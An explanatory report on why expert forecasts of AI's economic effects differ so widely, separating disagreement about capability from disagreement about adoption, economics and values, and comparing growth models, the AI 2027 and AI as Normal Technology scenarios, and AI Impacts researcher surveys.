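# How expert disagreement about AI's future capabilities shapes forecasts of its impact, and how scientific assessments report that disagreement

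## What forecasts of AI's impact are made of

Forecasts of the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how AI systems will affect economic growth, employment, security and other conditions of life, usually over five to thirty years. Economists, AI companies, research institutes and specialist forecasters publish these forecasts, which differ unusually widely, and governments consult them when planning regulation, training and public spending.

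In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That September the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that estimates the effects of economic policy, projected that AI would raise US output by 1.5% in total by 2035. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, had by then published GATE, a model whose default settings give growth in world output of 30% a year by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 such estimates, in which AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth.

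Forecasts differ widely even among well-informed experts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by 18% a year. Both are leading economists who published through the National Bureau of Economic Research, and Acemoglu won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Fortune (2026) similarly contrasted Amodei's warnings with the view of his colleague Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. These two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because McCrory described the labour market so far and Amodei's period runs to 2030.

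A common explanation for the spread in forecasts of AI's impact is that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Testing this explanation requires separating a forecast into its parts.

### From capability to effect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasts of AI's economic effects combine a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with one of how they will spread through the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, distinguishes three stages: first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it; then organisations put it into widely used products and workflows; finally, productivity, employment or security measurably changes. Language models largely drafted the RAND report, and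 researchers checked and revised it.

Two more steps are worth separating out. Before an organisation adopts a capable system, the system has to be reliable and cheap enough to pay for itself, and after AI has changed the world, someone has to judge whether the change is good. The full sequence is capability (what a system can do when given a task), reliability and cost, adoption (how far and how fast people and organisations use the capability), effect (what adopted AI changes in the world) and judgement. An economist who publishes only a GDP figure has still assumed something about every step before judgement.

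Paralegals sort documents, summarise evidence and draft routine filings for lawyers. AI surpasses people at this job, among others, in the fastest of the three scenarios that Karger and colleagues put to their respondents. Two forecasters may disagree about whether a system will be able to go through ten thousand emails, find the forty that matter to a lawsuit and draft a filing around them. One expects larger versions of today's systems to do this before 2030. The other thinks today's designs lack something, such as a grasp of cause and effect, and will keep failing in unusual cases until researchers invent a new approach. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

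Suppose both forecasters accept that the system can do the job, but that it makes a serious mistake in one filing out of twenty. A lawyer who cannot tell which one must read all twenty, so the firm saves only the difference between the time it takes to write a filing and the time it takes to check one. People with opposite expectations both take this problem seriously. *AI 2027* describes a scenario of extremely fast progress, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow diffusion. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, writers from both camps agree that they would not be very surprised if AI systems still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029, whatever their scores on benchmark versions of such tasks. Users may also misjudge how much time they save. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR, an organisation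 that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed that they had worked 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the trial is better evidence that users can misjudge the saving than of how much time current systems save.

The same disagreement about AI's reliability can be classed as one about capability or one about adoption, depending on how the analyst treats reliability. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as humans do today. Under that rule, a dispute over an AI system that gets one filing in twenty wrong is about capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in its account of the debate over jobs, lists brittleness and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the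 things that slow adoption by companies, which would make the same dispute one about adoption.

Law firms may also be slow to adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with quality. A lawyer is liable for what she signs, clients' papers are confidential, and a firm that bills by the hour earns less from faster work. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first took up electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that is weak evidence about how quickly law offices will change, because opening an account is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm. A stronger argument for fast adoption is that very capable systems might help solve the problems of their own deployment. If so, a forecaster's view of adoption depends partly on her view of capability.

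The next step in a forecast is the effect on jobs. If AI halves the paralegal hours that each case requires, and cheaper services double the number of cases, firms need as many paralegal hours as before. If the number of cases rises by only a fifth, they need 40% fewer. Forecasters who agree on everything up to this point can still disagree about how strongly demand responds and how quickly new kinds of work appear. The Carnegie Endowment treats job creation as one of the two core disputes in the debate. Karger and colleagues observe that standard economic models do not determine the short-run effect of rapid technological change on employment.

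People who accept the same forecast may still want different things done about it. The same event might make legal help cheaper for people who could never afford a lawyer and eliminate a common first job in the profession. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who share a forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

Some forecasters publish their assumptions step by step, and then the arithmetic is open to inspection. For the Penn Wharton projection, in Cunningham's summary, Alex Arnon took 40% of current GDP as open to substantial change by generative AI. He supposed that employers can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks, put the saving in labour costs at about 25% now and 40% in later decades, and expected 40–50% of workers to use the tools by the end of the first decade. A rough multiplication gives

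0.40 × 0.23 × 0.25 × 0.50 ≈ 1.2%,

which is near the published 1.5%; the full model lets the savings rise over time.

If AI affected all of GDP, every task were profitable to automate, and every worker used it, a 40% saving would produce a one-off gain of 40%, or about 3.4% a year if it all arrived within a decade. That is far more than Arnon forecasts, but still far less than 18% a year. In the model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that produces the 18%, machines replace scarce labour so completely that the supply of workers no longer limits output. This is a claim about economics, but the mechanism starts only if AI becomes capable enough to replace workers across the board. The share of the gap between Arnon and Korinek that is due to capability therefore depends partly on whether one counts this mechanism as economics or as capability.

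### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

Published dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. AGI has no agreed definition. Sarma and colleagues mostly use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions on their list require a system to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task, or to form and pursue complex goals of its own. "Transformative AI" is instead defined by its effect, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of growth. Someone who expects highly capable AI but slow adoption can therefore consistently give an early date for AGI and a late one for transformative AI.

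In the AI Impacts project's surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although occupations consist of tasks, the median date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report, explain this gap in two ways. Their summary attributes it to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, while a later chapter attributes it to how the researchers framed the question. Framing is the more likely explanation, because both survey questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside. The report also defines HLMI both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as machines that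 carry out most professions as well as a typical human, a lower standard that a system could meet long before the first.

A predicted date for one of these targets therefore can't be used as a predicted date for another, or for mass unemployment. For example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Forecasts are also hard to compare when their units differ. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points to US productivity growth every year for a decade after widespread adoption. Penn Wharton's figure of 1.5% is the total gain by 2035, roughly a tenth of what Goldman Sachs forecast.

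Differences in definitions and units explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide range of forecasts can come about in two ways. Imagine ten economists who forecast annual growth in 2050. In one version, all ten give 4% as their best estimate and admit that it could easily be 2% or 6%. In another, five are almost certain of 2% and five are almost certain of 6%. The average is 4% both times, and the pooled spread is the same. Statisticians separate the cases with an identity:

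total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their central estimates.

If each of the uncertain economists has a standard deviation of two percentage points, their panel has a total variance of 4, all of it from the economists' own uncertainty. The panel with two camps also has a total variance of 4, but all of it comes from disagreement between the economists.

Every member of the uncertain panel could endorse the summary "4%, probably between 2% and 6%", but nobody on the divided panel believes it. A report on the divided panel needs to include both positions, the basis for each, and the crux, which is the question whose answer would change a person's position. It should also note that at least half of the panel is badly overconfident, so evidence that could decide between the camps is worth gathering. A survey that collects one number from each person cannot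 distinguish the two panels, so Karger and colleagues asked for low, middle and high estimates on some questions.

Readers can also mistake a model's headline number for its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he does not personally predict 30% average annual growth in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong. Anyone who reads GATE's output as Erdil's opinion will overestimate how much he disagrees with other economists.

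### Two claims to test

A common explanation is that forecasts of AI's impact differ mostly because they assume different levels of AI capability. Cunningham writes, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues dispute this for long-run economic outcomes, based on a 2026 survey in which economists forecast the same outcomes with and without being told what level of AI capability to assume.

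If the claim is right, forecasters who assume the same level of AI capability should give similar figures for growth and jobs. Economic models should also converge when they assume the same capabilities, and opponents who discuss their differences should find that their disagreement depends on questions about AI systems. It would count against the claim if forecasts stayed just as far apart under a common scenario, or if people who agreed about AI capabilities still disagreed about the economy. Sarma and colleagues describe one such group, "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later.

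Respondents in such tests may interpret the same scenario differently, and researchers may mistake a disagreement about the AI's reliability for one about its effects, or the reverse. The result may also depend on which forecasters they compare. Disagreement about capabilities could explain most of the difference between Amodei's and Penn Wharton's forecasts, but relatively little of the difference between those of two economics professors.

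The other claim is that scientific assessments serve policy better than competing advocates do if they show where experts agree, where they disagree and why. Sarma and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that structured disagreement matters more than consensus and that decision-makers need to know whether experts diverge over facts, theories or values. They argue for this view but do not test it. Supporting evidence would include experiments in which people who read such an assessment understand expert opinion better than people who read rival advocates. It would also include decisions that officials can trace to the assessment and that remain sound under more than one of the forecasts it describes.

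Evidence that officials understand an assessment is not evidence that it influences their decisions, or the reverse. Officials might read an accurate account of expert disagreement and take it as a reason to wait, or they might never open it and instead base their decision on a well-timed briefing from a company or a campaign group. Assessments would also have less influence if they came out too late. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks), needed two interim updates in the autumn of 2025 because capabilities had advanced too quickly for its annual cycle.

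## Economic models and scenarios, and what each assumes

Economists have two main ways of forecasting how much AI will add to growth. They can estimate which of today's tasks AI will make cheaper and add up the savings, which usually gives between 0.07 and 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Or they can model an economy in which machines can do nearly all work, including research, which makes growth of 18% a year or more possible.

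### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting about total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital combined. If one part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, TFP in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. A 10% saving in an industry that makes up 5% of GDP therefore raises TFP by 0.5%.

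Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, list the four numbers that Acemoglu multiplies and where he found them. He starts with the tasks that AI could make significantly quicker, which account for 19.9% of GDP. He assumes companies would find it worth using AI on only 23% of these, based on a study of the share of computer vision tasks that US firms could profitably hand to AI at current costs. He multiplies the two figures (0.199 × 0.23 = 0.046) to estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of GDP within ten years.

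On those tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27%. This is the average of a 40% gain in an experiment with skilled professionals and a 14% gain among customer-service staff. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%. Altogether,

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.70%

over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The table below changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time, using the values that Aghion and Bunel prefer.

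| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | – | – | 6.8% |

Because the terms are multiplied together, doubling any one of them has the same effect. The gain would be 1.4% if AI could help with twice as many tasks, or if its abilities stayed the same but companies found it worth using on twice as many of the tasks it can help with. Economists can therefore publish the same estimate even if one is optimistic about the technology and another about how much companies will use it.

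Changing one input at a time probably understates the importance of capability, though, because a better AI system could help with more tasks, be worth using on more of them, and save more time on each. If all three inputs rose by half, the gain would be 3.4 times as large.

### Other economists' inputs

Aghion and Bunel put their own values into the same formula and estimate that AI adds 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, almost ten times Acemoglu's result. The gap is the product of three higher assumptions: the share of tasks exposed to AI is 3.0 times Acemoglu's, the share of those tasks worth automating is 2.2 times his, and the cost saving is 1.5 times his.

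The estimates of exposure differ threefold mostly because researchers measured exposure in different ways. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from researchers who judged, task by task, whether language models could save time. The 60% comes from researchers who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Both groups published in 2023, so the difference has little to do with disagreement about how good AI will become.

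Estimating the share of tasks worth automating requires a forecast of AI's cost. Acemoglu keeps the share at 23% for the whole decade, in effect assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If those costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. In estimating savings, they also include an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose by 56%, which Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrowly defined. Their formula gives 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest value of every input and 1.24 with the highest.

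Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect from past technologies instead of from tasks. Electricity raised productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and information technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points from the mid-1990s. If AI is comparable, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the gains from AI within the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move the gains to the 2050s, so the parallel is much weaker evidence about their timing than about their size.

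In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) treat adoption as a separate factor. They multiply a 30% gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the share of firms that regularly use AI in their core business. Their slow scenario assumes that AI spreads as fast as electricity did, the medium one as fast as computers and the internet, and the fast one as fast as mobile phones. Between 30% and about 60% of US firms would use AI in this way by 2034. They estimate that AI would add 0.4–1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The top of that range would match the contribution of computers and the internet during the 1990s boom.

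This estimate differs from Acemoglu's partly because of accounting. He applies the saving to labour costs only, which reduces it from 27% to 15%. Filippucci and colleagues reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office, so they count the full 30%. That choice nearly doubles the result, and two economists could disagree about it even if they agreed on everything about AI. Filippucci and colleagues also report labour productivity, which is about one and a half times as high as TFP because a more productive economy invests in more equipment per worker.

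The three scenarios assume only two levels of AI capability. The slow scenario uses the abilities of the language models of 2023, and the medium and fast scenarios add software built on top of those models. Only adoption differs between the medium and fast scenarios, and this raises the range across the G7 countries from 0.5–1.0 to 0.8–1.3 points. Estimated gains also differ between countries with access to the same AI. The estimates for Italy and Japan are lower, running from 0.2 to 0.8 points, because their firms adopt AI more slowly and finance, information technology and professional services make up less of their economies.

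Arnon's projection for Penn Wharton assumes, as Acemoglu's does, that 23% of tasks are worth automating. Karger and colleagues report that the projected gain is 1.5% by 2035 and only 3.7% by 2075, and that AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth in the long run. The boost to growth fades because AI lowers the cost of each task only once. When every firm that can profit from the tools has them, the economy is richer than it would have been without AI, but it no longer grows much faster. Aghion and Bunel also expect the boost from cheaper production to be temporary.

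### How tasks that AI cannot do hold growth down

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. When AI makes a large part of the economy much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on that part, and further improvements to it matter less.

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work to make, and AI takes over half of that work and does it instantly and for free. If the workers all move to the remaining steps, they can make at most twice as many products as before, and further improvements to the AI's half add nothing. If AI takes over 90% of the work, output can rise tenfold, and at 99% it can rise a hundredfold. The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter far more than the first few, so an economist who expects AI to do 90% of all work may forecast much less growth than one who expects 100%.

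The economist William Baumol described a similar effect, known as cost disease. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' pay has risen with everyone else's, so haircuts have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies this to AI and concludes that growth may depend on what is essential but hard to improve.

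*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) models the US economy as a set of industries that buy from one another. Industries that use AI become more productive, and their customers gain from cheaper supplies. But industries that AI improves little take up a growing share of GDP and pull down average productivity growth. On balance, AI in the model adds 0.25–0.6 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth. The drag is largest if AI improves only a few knowledge-intensive services, if customers don't buy much more of these as they get cheaper, and if workers and capital cannot move between industries. It would be smaller if AI combined with robotics also improved manual work. A later version covering 65 US industries, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), puts the contribution at up to 0.9 percentage points.

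Whether these bottlenecks persist depends partly on how capable machines become. More capable machines would remove the bottleneck if nursing, plumbing or courtroom advocacy stays expensive because no machine can do it well, but not if it stays expensive because people want a human to do it or the law requires one.

### AI that speeds up research

The task-based estimates also leave out AI that speeds up research. A cheaper way to draft legal documents gives the economy a one-time gain, but better research tools can raise the rate of new gains. Aghion and Bunel compare AI to calculus, which led to modern physics, and to better methods of polishing glass, which led to the microscope. They expect AI's effect on research to raise productivity growth permanently, but they do not quantify this effect or include it in their estimate.

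The extreme forecasts come from a feedback loop. AI does research, the research produces better technology (including better AI), and the better AI does more research. Working against the loop, new ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A simple model includes both:

g = c × R × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When people do the research, R grows only as fast as a society can train and pay more scientists. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes g = c × A^(1−β). Growth then speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1.

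Suppose technology takes ten years to double, and each doubling lets AI do twice as much research. If each doubling also requires one and a half times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long. The second doubling then takes 7.5 years, the third takes 5.6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years. Physical limits would intervene long before technology became infinite, but growth could be extraordinary in the meantime. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the intervals lengthen to 15 and then 22.5 years, and growth slows even though AI is doing all the research. Economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore still disagree about whether growth will explode, if they differ on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

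Research also has bottlenecks. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, an AI system that suggests new materials. It can identify several million candidates, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

Very fast growth is possible even without the research loop if machines can do everything that workers do, because society could then keep reinvesting output in more machines without running short of people to operate them. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, people reinvest 40% of output, and 6% of machines wear out each year. Output then grows 10% a year (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.06) for as long as materials and energy last.

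Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines AGI as the ability to perform every task that humans can. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that AI can perform increasingly complex ones, mastering them all within 20 years in one scenario and within five in a more aggressive one. The growth of 18% a year comes from an economy with AGI, in which, as Karger and colleagues summarise it, wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. But if task complexity has no upper limit, and enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can keep rising indefinitely. The forecast depends heavily on whether the complexity of human work has a limit, which nobody has measured.

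Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as growth roughly ten times faster than in recent decades. Their main argument for it is that an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one. The arguments against it include regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Even forecasters who assume this capability can therefore be very uncertain about its effect. Besiroglu also co-authored the estimate of falling computing costs used in Aghion and Bunel's far lower forecast, so the two forecasts do not rest on competing data.

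| Source | Assumed capability | Assumed adoption | Time span | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI speeds up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP | 23% of those tasks | 10 years | TFP: +0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI speeds up tasks worth 60% of GDP | 50% of those tasks, as computing gets cheaper | 10 years | TFP: +0.68 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Language models of 2023, alone or with added software | 30% to about 60% of US firms | To 2034 | US labour productivity: +0.4–1.3 points a year |
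| Arnon | AI substantially changes work worth 40% of GDP | 23% of exposed tasks; 40–50% of workers after ten years | To 2075 | GDP: 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Korinek and Suh | AI can do every human task, within 5 or 20 years | No separate delay | Before and after AGI | Could exceed 18% a year |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace human labour broadly | Fast, unless regulation or physical limits prevent it | To 2100 | About a 50% chance of explosive growth |

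In the table, only the two forecasts of very fast growth assume AI that can replace workers in general. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, noticed the same pattern when they plotted five published scenarios as paths of world GDP per person. They attribute the spread between these paths largely to the fact that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. They also note that the low estimates consider only models of about GPT-4's generation. GPT-4 scored 27% on one framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57%.

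This is only weak evidence that forecasters disagree mainly about capability. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say that the low estimates also assume slow adoption and limited demand, and that the high ones also assume that AI will improve itself and that productivity will then explode. Because these assumptions change together, comparing the estimates cannot show how much each one contributes to the difference. A fair test would be to put the level of capability Korinek assumes into a model with Baumol's bottlenecks, or to limit Korinek's model to the AI of 2023.

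### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 contain no growth model but explain more fully how capability and adoption might affect each other. *AI 2027* is a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

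*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI that can do AI research, and tracks how much this speeds up the company's progress. Early in 2026, AI assistance makes progress on algorithms 50% faster. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that programs better than any human and runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress is then only four times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone, because programming is only part of research and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. By September a successor that is also better at other parts of research has raised this to about fifty times, and AI that surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task follows around the end of the year.

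This requires hardly any adoption outside OpenBrain, which uses its best systems internally for months before customers get anything comparable. AI can therefore advance by several generations while most firms are still learning to use an old one. Wide adoption comes later, as a result of greater capability. In 2028 superintelligent systems design robots and factories, and the United States and China, each afraid of falling behind, set up special economic zones where the usual rules do not slow construction.

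Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, but they expect the development and adoption of useful products to move much more slowly than progress in AI methods, such as better language models. A high score on a bar exam is poor evidence that a system can practise law, because exams test what is easy to test. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, they think safety will and should limit the speed of adoption. They give the example of a sepsis prediction tool that hospitals adopted based on its developer's claims and that later turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

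They also draw on the history of electric power, which Aghion and Bunel describe in more detail. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and replacing the steam engine with an electric motor changed little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory, which often meant rebuilding it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption also limits capability. Much of the knowledge an AI system would need to do a job is unwritten and held inside organisations. Developers learn it by deploying a system, seeing where it fails and improving it, as they have with self-driving cars. Customers, managers and regulators take part in every round, so the process cannot move much faster than they do. AI that sped up the invention of new methods would still have to go through this process before it had large economic effects.

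The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can learn what it needs to know inside an AI company. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think that a company can automate its own research, and that the resulting systems will be capable enough to overcome most obstacles outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the most valuable abilities come only from use in the world. This disagreement is hard to classify as being about either capability or adoption, because each group's forecast of one depends on its view of the other.

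### What the models reveal about disagreement

Models and scenarios can show which assumptions could produce the range of published forecasts. Plausible changes to the inputs of task-based models can raise AI's estimated contribution to annual growth from 0.07 percentage points to more than 1. Double-digit growth requires both AI that can replace workers almost everywhere and an economy in which no bottleneck cancels the effect.

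Models and scenarios cannot show which of these assumptions forecasters disagree about. An economist who calculates the effect of 2023's AI may well expect AGI by 2040. Economists can also agree on a result for different reasons. For example, one economist might think that AI can help with 40% of the economy but is worth using on only a quarter of that, while another thinks that it can help with 20% but is worth using on half of that. Both would conclude that AI will affect 10% of GDP, and their growth forecasts would be identical. Someone would have to ask them about capability and adoption separately to find out that they disagree.

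## Surveys of experts and the public

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and later checks their accuracy, has run a standing panel of experts since 2025. Both have found wide disagreement about what AI will be able to do and what effects it will have. Their results also show that changing a question's wording can move the average answer by decades, so some of the apparent disagreement between forecasts comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

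### When researchers expect human-level AI

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues to take its third survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 of them, or 15%, responded. Some gave forecasts for HLMI, others for full automation of labour. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers to show how the probability rises over time, then averaged the curves. The dates mentioned earlier, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, are the years in which the average reached 50%.

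These dates are often reported as the view of a typical researcher, but an average of probabilities can be far from the typical answer. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40% but the middle answer is 20%.

AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

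| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. In that time, their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved only one year earlier on average. The task dates had less room to move because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years. Still, the general mood about AI may affect forecasts of a distant, vaguely imagined milestone more than forecasts of a particular skill.

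### Why similar questions give different dates

Researchers in all four surveys expected full automation of labour more than half a century after HLMI, although logically it should arrive no later.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to be the cause, because AI Impacts assigned the versions of its questions at random. Some respondents may think that an occupation involves more than the tasks in it. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four of them (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of one that would be among the last to become automatable.

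Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work, and then tried to think of a job even harder to automate, will probably give a later date than someone who reads only the words "every task". If so, many researchers work out a forecast when asked, using whatever examples come to mind, rather than reporting one they already hold.

AI Impacts also tested a subtler change by asking half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

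Two surveys cannot show whether opinion has changed if respondents gave years in one and probabilities in the other. Repeating the same questions is much more informative. Even the later of the two 2023 answers put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, sooner than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022, so researchers did come to expect it earlier.

Definitions can matter just as much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a far lower standard than HLMI, so some people who say that AGI has arrived may have the same view of today's systems as some who expect HLMI in the 2040s. Respondents also disagreed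 about capability itself, with 52.4% saying that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough and 19.4% saying that current methods were enough. The sample is too small to tell us much about researchers in general.

### How far researchers disagree

Wording cannot explain why people who read the same question give different answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examined the individual responses to the 2023 survey. Among researchers asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, the middle 70% gave answers from 7 to 50 years away. For full automation of labour, their answers ranged from 20 to 200 years.

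Respondents' forecasts of full automation resemble those of the divided panel of economists described earlier, in which nobody believes the average. Adamczewski found one large group whose forecasts imply that full automation will almost certainly not be feasible by 2100 and another whose forecasts imply that it almost certainly will. Some of this split may come from combining people who named years with people who named probabilities. Forecasts for HLMI also varied widely but did not form two distinct groups.

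Published charts can understate how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues draw a confidence band around their average curve, and the band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because they surveyed more people and could measure the average more precisely, not because researchers' views had converged. Adamczewski recommends showing the range of individual forecasts instead. When he combined the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048. He also found that other publications had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the date for full automation, so most readers will have seen only the earlier date.

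### What researchers think HLMI would do

AI Impacts also asked researchers how good or bad the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point. This is a rough test of the claim that people disagree mainly about capability, because everyone had to assume the same capability.

Their answers still differed widely. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Individual answers ranged from near certainty of a good future to near certainty of a bad one. Researchers who accept that machines will outperform people at everything can evidently still disagree widely about the consequences. This evidence is limited, because respondents could imagine HLMI arriving at different speeds and under different governments, and because calling an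 outcome "good" involves a judgement as well as a prediction. The answers also provide little information about growth or employment.

They also disagree about the best pace of AI progress. In the fourth survey, 34% said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current speed.

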